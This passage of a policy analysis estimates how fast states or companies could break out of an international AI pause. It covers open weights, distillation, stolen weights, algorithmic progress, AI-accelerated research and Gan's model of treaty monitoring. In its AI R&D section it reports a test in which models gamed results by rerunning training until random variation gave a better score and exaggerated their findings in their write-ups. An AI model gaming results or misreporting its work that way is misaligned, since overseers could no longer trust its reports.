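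Attempts to copy the bomb were slow too. The Soviet Union got a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos and still took five years. These times include producing the plutonium, so they don't measure how long it takes to learn bomb design.

Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory founded in September 1952, avoids that problem because it had access to the national stock of bomb material and to Los Alamos's documents. Its first two bombs failed, and it had no successful test until March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. But its designers had deliberately tried something new, so only part of the delay was due to inexperience, and the rest came from attempting an advance.

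An American experiment suggests the opposite. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) recounts how a government laboratory hired three young physicists in the 1960s, none of them weapons experts, and asked them to design a bomb from public information. According to Nautilus, they submitted a design after three years of part-time work, and a weapons designer eventually told them it would have worked. However, MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is largely about building a bomb, which the physicists never had to do.

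Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a weapons programme but doesn't stop it. He also points out that skills can be built into equipment. Copying DNA once took a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, puts more weight on management. He counts seven nuclear weapons projects that began before 1970, and all of them succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, taking 17 years on average. The technology had become easier to get, so Hymans blames the decline on political leaders who bullied their scientists, demanded impossible deadlines or replaced competent managers. A Carnegie Endowment review (2013) contrasts Yugoslavia, whose generals never produced the bomb that Tito ordered, with China,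 where a gifted manager protected the scientists from interference.

The 17-year average combines South Africa's five years, Pakistan's 18 and North Korea's 29. Later projects also faced export controls and foreign sabotage, so Hymans's numbers alone aren't enough to tell how much of the delay came from bad management.

### Does the same hold for AI?

DeepSeek and xAI took a year and a half to catch up, much less time than OpenAI took to get from its first language models to GPT-4. Copying the atomic bomb, by contrast, took longer than inventing it. The speed of these AI entrants suggests that the need for tacit knowledge would not slow a violator by many years.

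Several differences explain this. AI engineers can move between companies, while Los Alamos scientists could not work for the Soviet Union. A newcomer to AI can buy most of the equipment, including working chips, and download free training software that others have debugged. AI teams also learn faster from their mistakes, because they can run hundreds of small experiments a week, while bomb designers could run only a few full tests a year.

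But Amazon had chips and money and did not reach the frontier on the same schedule, and Llama 4 disappointed although Meta had more chips than almost anyone. Management probably played some part at Meta. Fortune (2026) reports that staff "felt whiplashed" as Wang and Zuckerberg rebuilt the team. But Musk is a hands-on manager, and xAI got near the frontier in 19 months, so Hymans's theory fits AI companies only loosely.

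It may fit a secret government project better. Such a project can't advertise jobs or point to a successful public product, which, as *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out, makes hiring much easier. Its staff couldn't discuss problems with friends at other companies, and a frightened leader might demand results too early. A government that secretly drafts an existing team would avoid most of the learning but might still have these troubles.

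The delay therefore depends on who is breaking out. For Google it is close to zero. China has several experienced teams, but might lose a few months if it forced them to merge, since each has its own software and methods. The rich state in the previous section would have to recruit from scratch. With the four-month data centre, its 10²⁷ FLOP run would finish after about 14 months, or almost 22 if its team needed 12 months to prepare. With a 16-month data centre, the same 12 months would add no delay, because the team would be ready before the building.

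### Which data would a violator lack?

| Kind of data | Time for a newcomer to get it | Would a secret project lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Days to download, weeks to clean | No |
| Licensed books, news and archives | Months to negotiate | Only if it respected copyright |
| Expert-written tasks | Months | Partly |
| Simulated environments | Months | Probably not |
| User interactions | A year or more with a popular product | Yes, unless it had saved some |

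The times are rough judgments. Web text is the easiest kind of data to obtain because so much of it is free. FineWeb, a cleaned collection that the company Hugging Face published in 2024, contains 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train the model behind R1. It takes up 44 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can download in about ten hours. A frontier team would filter it further and add code, scientific papers and other languages.

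A company spends months negotiating licences with publishers, but a government already breaking a treaty is unlikely to wait for permission. It could also order its own libraries and companies to hand over their archives.

Expert-written tasks take longer because people have to write and check them. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on Muse Spark's health data. If 1,000 experts each write ten usable tasks a week, they produce 100,000 in ten weeks. At the same rate, a secret project with only fifty trusted experts would need almost four years. It could avoid this delay by hiring outside experts through an ordinary data company, since people who write such tasks often don't know which model the tasks are for.

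In a simulated environment, the model practises on a copy of, say, an online shop or an office computer. Programmers can build many of these at once, and a secret project could buy some from suppliers or make its own. Running them takes ordinary servers as well as AI chips, but doesn't involve outsiders.

Only a product with many users can supply records of real people using the model, including their corrections and complaints. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* mentions the objection that secret projects might fall short because training a powerful model might require serving it to customers. SpaceX's agreement to buy the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion suggests that this data is valuable, although the price also covered a business and its staff. But DeepSeek had few users before it released R1, so it got near the frontier without much of this data. Current models that work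 for hours on a customer's software may depend more on user data. An existing company would have years of saved records, and it could keep serving a permitted model to collect new ones.

For most violators, data would thus add months at worst, and nothing if the data centre takes longer.

### Could an agreement count people and data?

An agreement could require companies to declare their research staff and let inspectors interview them. As a precedent, UN inspectors in Iraq had the right to interview weapons scientists privately in 2002 and 2003. Staff declarations would help inspectors notice if fifty pre-training engineers disappeared from a company at once.

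Staff counts would not support a numerical limit. The parties would have to agree on who counts as a frontier researcher, and a company could change someone's title or move the work to a contractor. Even though xAI wasn't trying to hide anything, the two figures for its staff differ by a factor of five, probably because they use different dates and definitions. A treaty also can't make researchers forget what they know. Data is no easier to limit, because a government can copy it as easily as it can copy model weights.

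Intelligence agencies can still make useful estimates. They can follow who signs research papers, who travels to conferences and who suddenly stops doing both. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Today Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI cautions that postings show which roles a company wants to fill, not whom it already employs. A covert project would also avoid advertising its jobs.

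These estimates are too uncertain to justify a longer detection time. Even the rich state could hire experienced foreign staff, spend its year of learning on permitted models, and break no rule until the run began. Inspectors would then have nine and a half months to catch it instead of almost 22.

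## How much time does copying existing models save?

The estimates so far assume that an actor trains its model from scratch. A real violator would start from the best existing model it could get. It could download a model with public weights, train its own model on a stronger model's answers, or obtain weights that a company keeps secret.

### Open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further. The strongest in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released the weights on November 4. The model's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights. The strongest American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1.

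*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a general capability index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. An open model's lag grows by a day every day, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's was only 64 days when its weights came out.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its method favors open models, because it counts one as caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's usual 14 points a year.

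The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private tests probably better reflect the capabilities a violator would get.

Government testers also tend to find longer lags than Raschka. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months for earlier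 open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

Extrapolating a shrinking lag to zero can give a misleading date. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, did this for one popular index and got December 3, 2026, but doubted the result because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a different index. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the popular index, ahead of several leading closed models and three points behind the best (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). A benchmark can't show which model is ahead once every good model passes it, and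 Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all models by a single set of benchmarks, since each belongs to a particular era.

The best open model lags public closed models by a reasonable estimate of three to eight months. It must lag unreleased models by longer.

### What further training can add

The lag is the age of the violator's starting point, and catching up could take more or less time than that. Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some idea of how fast further training can work. According to the announcement on the Kimi website, Moonshot made it by giving Kimi K3, released in July, much more post-training (all training after pre-training, including reinforcement learning) instead of pre-training a new model. Z.ai improved GLM-5.2 in the same way, and said of GLM-5.3 that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

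By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out about 100 days later. So Moonshot made roughly 131 days of frontier progress in about 100 days without a new base model. At that pace, closing a 93-day lag behind a fixed frontier would take about ten weeks.

Most violators would be slower. Moonshot trained the model on tasks from hundreds of fields, which it created and checked with its own software. Someone who downloads the weights gets neither the tasks nor the software. Reinforcement learning would also require holding many copies of the model in memory. At one byte per weight, even one copy takes 35 H100s, over twice as many as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities.

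A weak base model also limits what post-training can achieve. The blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind the frontier overall, with a smaller gap in post-training and a larger one in pre-training. A violator whose base model is too weak may have to pre-train a better one, and open releases help less with that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

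Under a low cap on training compute, further training may be unnecessary. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP to train, almost six times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Anyone who downloaded it already has a model that the proposed treaty would prohibit training.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely, as pre-training does with ordinary text. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

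Training on good worked solutions from a teacher model saves a lot of effort. A student model that almost always fails a task learns little from reinforcement learning, but after training on the teacher's solutions it may succeed often enough to improve through reinforcement learning. The teacher's answers can also replace many of the tasks and solutions that experts would otherwise spend months writing.

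Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million in about six weeks, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

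These numbers are large for customer accounts but small for training data. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train the model behind R1. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. A model of that design uses 37 billion weights at a time, so one pass over the data takes

**6 × (37×10⁹) × (32×10⁹) ≈ 7×10²¹ FLOP.**

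At 40% utilisation, 100 H100s would finish this distillation run in about two days. The run uses under 1% of the compute limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so a rule based only on the size of each new training run would miss it. Anthropic notes that developers still need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. They need a good student model and have to run experiments on it, which takes much more compute than the final distillation run.

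A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies and calls distillation the "core" of their strategy. It finds that distillation makes their development times "significantly shorter" but doesn't estimate by how much. It also alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out on June 9 and Kimi K3 on July 16. Moonshot would therefore have had about five weeks to collect and use the data, which suggests that distillation can work very fast.

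The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. That claim is harder to accept, because both models came out months after the original R1 and could only have contributed to later versions.

Chinese commentators reject the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. The first point is true, but the accusations are about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. However, the counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

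Even if all the counts are right, they don't show how much of the progress came from copying. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says that benchmarks can't separate these from the effects of distillation. Kimi K2.5, for example, came six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, using about an eleventh as much training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Ordinary progress in methods would explain a factor of 1.7, leaving a factor of almost seven unexplained. Distillation could account for some of the rest, but so could better engineering, tuning to public tests, or an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

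Anthropic argued in May that the United States could extend its lead from "at least several months" to between 12 and 24 months by stopping both distillation and Chinese access to restricted chips. Even by this estimate, distillation would account for only part of the increase.

Distilled skills may also be uneven, because a student model learns mostly from questions that the developer asked and the teacher model answered. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason.

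In a breakout, distillation mainly helps a developer reproduce existing capabilities faster. It is probably one of the ways Gan's follower learns from the leader, and it becomes less useful as the student model's capabilities approach the teacher's. A company can close a suspected violator's accounts, but the violator keeps any answers it has already saved.

### Stolen weights

An actor with a copy of a closed model's weights can run as many instances as its chips allow, train the model further, and remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. It can also use the model to write code and plan experiments for its own research, or distil it without limits on accounts or prompts.

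The weights don't include the training data, the code that produced them, or records of failed experiments. The actor may also have to write its own software to run the model efficiently. Without the rest of the development programme, it can fine-tune the model but would struggle to pre-train a successor, while the developer keeps its own copy and its team.

In an open race, a stolen model loses value quickly because developers keep building better ones. During a pause, it would stay at the frontier for as long as everyone else complied. It could also be better than any public model, because companies don't release some of their strongest models.

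Outsiders could steal a model's weights, but a government could also seize them from a developer under its control or from a cloud company that runs the developer's models. An American or Chinese breakout might therefore begin with weights that the country's own companies developed.

The leading developers' published security claims are limited. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights of its strongest models, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These controls were mainly meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic did not claim protection against sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. The same year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks that require stronger security for more dangerous models. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that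 protecting weights from the most capable states would take much more investment over the following years.

These announcements don't show that a major power would fail to get a copy. Outsiders can't measure the chance of theft well, so theft belongs in a separate scenario.

### One actor, three starting points

Suppose a state with an experienced team and a finished data centre wants to match a closed model that took 10²⁷ FLOP, a fifth of it for reinforcement learning. As before, utilisation is 40% in pre-training and 10% in reinforcement learning. All the other inputs are illustrative:

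- From nothing, the state needs five months of experiments, both stages of training, and a month of testing.
- From an open model, it needs two months to prepare tasks, half of the reinforcement learning, and a month of testing.
- From a copy of the closed model, it needs a month to get the model running.

| Starting point | Months with 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 | With 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
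| Nothing | 158 | 21 | 9 |
| An open model | 41 | 7 | 4 |
| A copy of the closed model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Copying saves the most time for an actor with few chips. With 500,000 H100s, copying the open model saves five months. With 10,000, which might be all that a covert project could hide, it saves almost ten years, but training would still take 41 months, far longer than a run is worth continuing. Such a project could realistically match the closed model only by obtaining its weights. Even then, at the ratio in Dean's scenario, the project's chips could run fewer than 4,000 copies of a ten-trillion-weight model.

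The middle row is the least certain. Moonshot's recent pace suggests that an experienced company with its own tasks could need less than seven months. If the open model's base were too weak, the state would have to go back to pre-training, and its total could approach the figure in the first row.

The table also stops at the level of the closed model. If an agreement allowed that model and prohibited anything better, all three versions of the state would still have to improve on it to exceed the limit. The state with the copy would start first and could use the model in its research.

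### Deleting the strongest models

Some supporters of a pause want an agreement to require developers to delete their most capable weights, so that violators would have to start from weaker models. The aim is to keep everyone two to three years away from a dangerous model. Better models speed up research on their successors, so progress may be fastest just below the danger level, and deletion would move violators back to a level where progress is slower. It would also remove the best teacher models for distillation.

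In this proposal, deleting models and limiting chips can partly replace each other. Negotiators could keep a stronger model and allow fewer chips, or delete it and allow more. If someone published a much more efficient training method, the parties could respond by deleting the strongest remaining model.

Open releases limit how much time deletion can add. Nobody can recall the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded, so a violator could start from that model even if every developer deleted every closed model. In the example above, deletion moves a violator with 100,000 chips from the last row of the table to the middle one, which adds six months. If no good open model existed, deletion would add 20 months. For a violator with 500,000 chips, deletion adds three months, compared with eight if no good open model existed.

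This floor rises with each better open release and can't fall. An agreement to stop releasing stronger open models would therefore be most useful before the next one is released. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Anthropic said in May that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open releases, but Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

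Deletion has other weaknesses. Inspectors can't confirm that a government has destroyed every copy of a model. The engineers would still know how they built it. Unless the agreement also covered the training data and code, a developer could repeat the training run without most of the original experiments. Other companies' models would also keep whatever they had already learned from the deleted one.

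An agreement that deleted models like Anthropic's Mythos Preview could also leave software's defenders worse off than attackers. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open model GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks before users receive the update, for about $1,000 each. Defenders would lose their best tool, while attackers could go on using GLM-5.3.

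## How does breakout time change while an agreement lasts?

Breakout time usually shortens while an agreement lasts, even if every party complies. Companies keep installing chips, researchers find ways to train the same model with less computing power, and AI systems do more of the research. A limit that gives a year's warning when governments sign it may give only a few months' warning two years later.

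A cap on training runs does not by itself stop these trends. Worldwide chip sales have recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If a violator's chip stock grew at that rate, a run that takes 290 days when the agreement is signed would take 116 days a year later, and better methods would shorten it further.

### Better methods

Algorithmic progress lowers the computing power needed for a given capability. Epoch AI estimates that the requirement falls to a third each year. The table applies this rate to a 10²⁷ FLOP run, which takes about 290 days on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

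| Years after signing | FLOP for the same capability | Days on 100,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 290 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3×10²⁶ | 97 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.1×10²⁶ | 32 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7×10²⁵ | 11 | 3,700 |

After three years, the run takes less than two weeks on 100,000 chips. A violator could instead spend the full 290 days and use only 3,700 chips, which are much easier to hide. Progress also weakens any limit stated in FLOP. After a little over six years at this rate, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose would produce a model as capable as a 10²⁷ FLOP run does today.

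The whole project shortens less than the training run does. In the previous section's example, a state with an experienced team and 100,000 H100s, starting from nothing, needed 21 months to match a closed model. It would need about 11 months if it started a year later, eight if it started two years later, and just under seven if it started three years later. In the three-year case, experiments and testing would take six of those months, and more efficient training would not shorten them.

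The threefold rate is uncertain. The AI Futures Project estimates that having a tenth of the chips would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast methods are improving now. After three years, the run in the table would take 36 days if methods improved twofold a year, and about two days if they improved fivefold a year.

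Falling prices suggest rapid progress but don't show how fast it is. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than for any other transformative technology in history. But developers can cut prices by using cheaper chips or smaller models, without reducing the computing power needed for training.

The threefold estimate also comes from years when companies spent freely on experiments. An agreement that took away the chips for experiments would probably slow the search for better methods, although methods already published would keep spreading.

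### AI systems that do research

The pace may already have increased because of AI. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

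*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it.

If methods were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 3^1.9, or about eight, in a year. After one year, the 290-day run would then take 36 days, instead of 97 at the earlier rate. METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. The run would take 87 days at the low end of that range and 12 days at the high end.

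Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details might help its competitors speed up. If that explanation is accurate, Anthropic has know-how that would shorten a rival's breakout time. The estimate also covers mainly tasks with clear answers, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that the earlier Anthropic scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

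Independent tests were slower to show any change. IFP notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index in November with a score above the earlier trend, but one model's score is weak evidence of a lasting change.

There is also a dispute about whether Anthropic has passed its own warning threshold, which is AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considers it plausible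 that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has crossed it.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly affects breakout time, but a delay in learning about an acceleration could matter a lot. The acceleration that METR measured began around October 2025, and the public learned of it in November 2026. Negotiators who relied on published evidence to tighten a limit would have been about a year late. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also warns that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

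Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. The share was under 1% in February, and Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. One copy of Claude studied how staff did them and another rated the degree of automation, so an error in Claude's judgment of its own role could bias the result.

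Research gets only modestly faster when Claude leads 26% of the work. Suppose the tasks are equally long and are done one after another. If those Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. METR's higher figure is still plausible because Claude collaborates on or leads over 90% of the work and may speed up much of it.

AI is much less impressive when it has to do a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in October in which Epoch AI gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better post-training method. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed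 training, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and both exaggerated their findings in their write-ups.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. So the models had trouble reproducing a published method as well as inventing one. The test was small, however. Its 3,000 GPU-hours would take 100,000 chips about two minutes, and a company can let its models run far more experiments.

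*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that most evidence of progress comes from tasks whose results are easy to check. In each of two case studies, agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

These findings suggest that AI currently speeds up an experienced team but can't replace one. It should therefore shorten breakout time more for Google or DeepSeek than for a rich state without researchers. It also probably helps more with reproduction than with an advance, because a team reproducing a model can judge its progress against a known result.

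Breakout time could change within the term of an agreement. Cotra finds that if the acceleration of AI R&D compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar extrapolation and stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent it. But IFP thinks even full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress. Negotiators can't safely assume either outcome. Even if an agreement froze AI capability at today's level, a violator could still use the permitted models for research, and run more copies of them each year as its chip stock grew.

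### Gan's clock

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* combines growing computing power with the cost of monitoring to calculate how long an agreement could last. When a leader stops and a follower secretly continues, learning from the leader closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research closes a fixed amount. Gan shows that the follower catches up after

**T\* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.**

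- T\* is the catch-up time in months.
- δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader.
- G₀ is the gap in capability when the leader stops.
- a is the capability that the follower adds each month through its own research.
- u is therefore the ratio of learning to own research when the leader stops.

For a follower that is six months behind and takes twelve months to catch up, u is about 3.9 and δ about 13%.

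The formula assumes that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. In Gan's full model, computing power doubles every six months and the pace of research rises with its square root, so the pace doubles every year even if capability stays the same. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause faces the same gap as one that cheats from the start, but does its own research twice as fast.

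Doubling *a* in the formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and quadrupling *a* cuts it to 5.1. In the full model, where research also speeds up as the follower's AI improves, the catch-up time is 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. The capability gap stays the same over those two years, so monitoring the gap alone would not reveal the shorter catch-up time.

A detection system can therefore become too slow even if it works as designed. Suppose it needs ten months to find a violation. If a follower cheats from the first day, the system finds the violation two months before the follower catches up. If the follower waits a year before cheating, the system finds the violation more than a month after the follower has caught up.

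### What monitoring would have to achieve

Gan next asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring. Each country's outcome gets a score:

- 2.5 if both comply
- 3.2 for a breakout that nobody answers in time
- 1.0 for an open race
- 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances

If the leader finds out in time, it restarts its programme, and both end up in the race. A cheater therefore gets 1.0 if the leader catches it in time and 3.2 if not. With a probability q of timely detection, cheating pays no more than complying when

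**q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,**

which requires q to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. In this example, a one in three chance of timely detection is enough to deter a breakout.

A follower that cheated anyway, perhaps because its leader was desperate or overconfident, would still succeed 68% of the time. The agreement holds only because a government gains nothing on average by cheating, which is a much weaker standard than the timing test.

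Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring. At Gan's assumed prices, this would cost each country 5.2 points, but each gains only 1.5 points by cooperating instead of racing. If each country spent all 1.5 points on monitoring, a breakout would still have a 51% chance of success.

As the catch-up time shrinks, the same 32% chance has to fit into fewer months, so the monitoring has to find violations faster.

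| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Average months to a finding that would deter a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 |

The average detection times can be longer than the catch-up times because the monitoring only has to succeed about a third of the time. The fastest system that both countries would pay for takes 18 months on average to detect a violation, which is enough as long as catch-up takes at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum catch-up time the critical window. The catch-up time falls below it at month 18.9, and after that at least one government would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

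The date is sensitive to the cost of monitoring and the speed of the response. Halving the cost moves the date to month 31.8, while doubling the cost means the agreement can't start. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme, the date falls to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9.

Joint safety research would extend the agreement. If the follower committed to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors could confirm that the follower was doing it, cooperation would become safer and therefore more valuable to both countries. In Gan's example, this moves the last date to month 25.5.

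A short pause may work without detecting cheating. If the pause ends before a cheating follower can catch up, the leader restarts on schedule and still ahead, even if it never learned of the cheating. In this calibration, this holds for any pause shorter than twelve months.

### How far to trust the model

The payoffs are assumptions, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. If both countries valued control four times as highly and everything else stayed the same, the chance of detection needed to deter a breakout would rise from 32% to 60%.

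Gan's game also assumes much lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario that supplies its other inputs, in which a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader who believed this would rather wait than answer a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone at first. After six months of safety research a race would look survivable, but monitoring would become too expensive soon afterwards, so the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the risk of catastrophe in a race were about 28% instead, the agreement would last only until month 0.1.

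The lead and the catch-up time are scenario inputs based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements of the United States or China. The assumed doubling time for computing power is shorter than the nine months Epoch AI estimates for new capacity. If the follower's computing power doubled only every nine months, the simple formula would give about 25 months, instead of 17, before the catch-up time falls below the critical window.

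A more capable follower would leave less time for an agreement. In Gan's main example, the follower does its own research as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power. China has received about 14% as much AI computing power as the United States since 2022, which by Gan's square-root rule would support research at 37% of the American pace. Gan calculates results for followers at 27% and 42% of the leader's pace. The slower follower needs 9.1 months to catch up, and the last workable date is month 8.0. The faster one needs 7.6 months, and the last workable date is month 2.5. The comparison with China is rough because it assumes equally good chips and researchers, but it suggests the main example gives too much time for an agreement between these two countries.

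A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, which is below the critical window on the agreement's first day. Deterring this follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so the agreement could start only if monitoring were much cheaper.

In the model, a secret programme's computing power also grows as fast as the country's total. A real covert project would have to hide the additional chips, and if it couldn't, its research would not speed up in this way. By the simple formula, a follower with only 1.5% of the chips it needs for full speed would take about 26 months to catch up. The actual time may be longer, because the formula assumes that the follower needs no chips to use what it learns from the leader.

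The follower in Gan's scenario overtakes the leader but still reaches the final milestone second, so overtaking may not be decisive. The 18.9 months therefore matter only if a country could do serious harm with a temporary lead.

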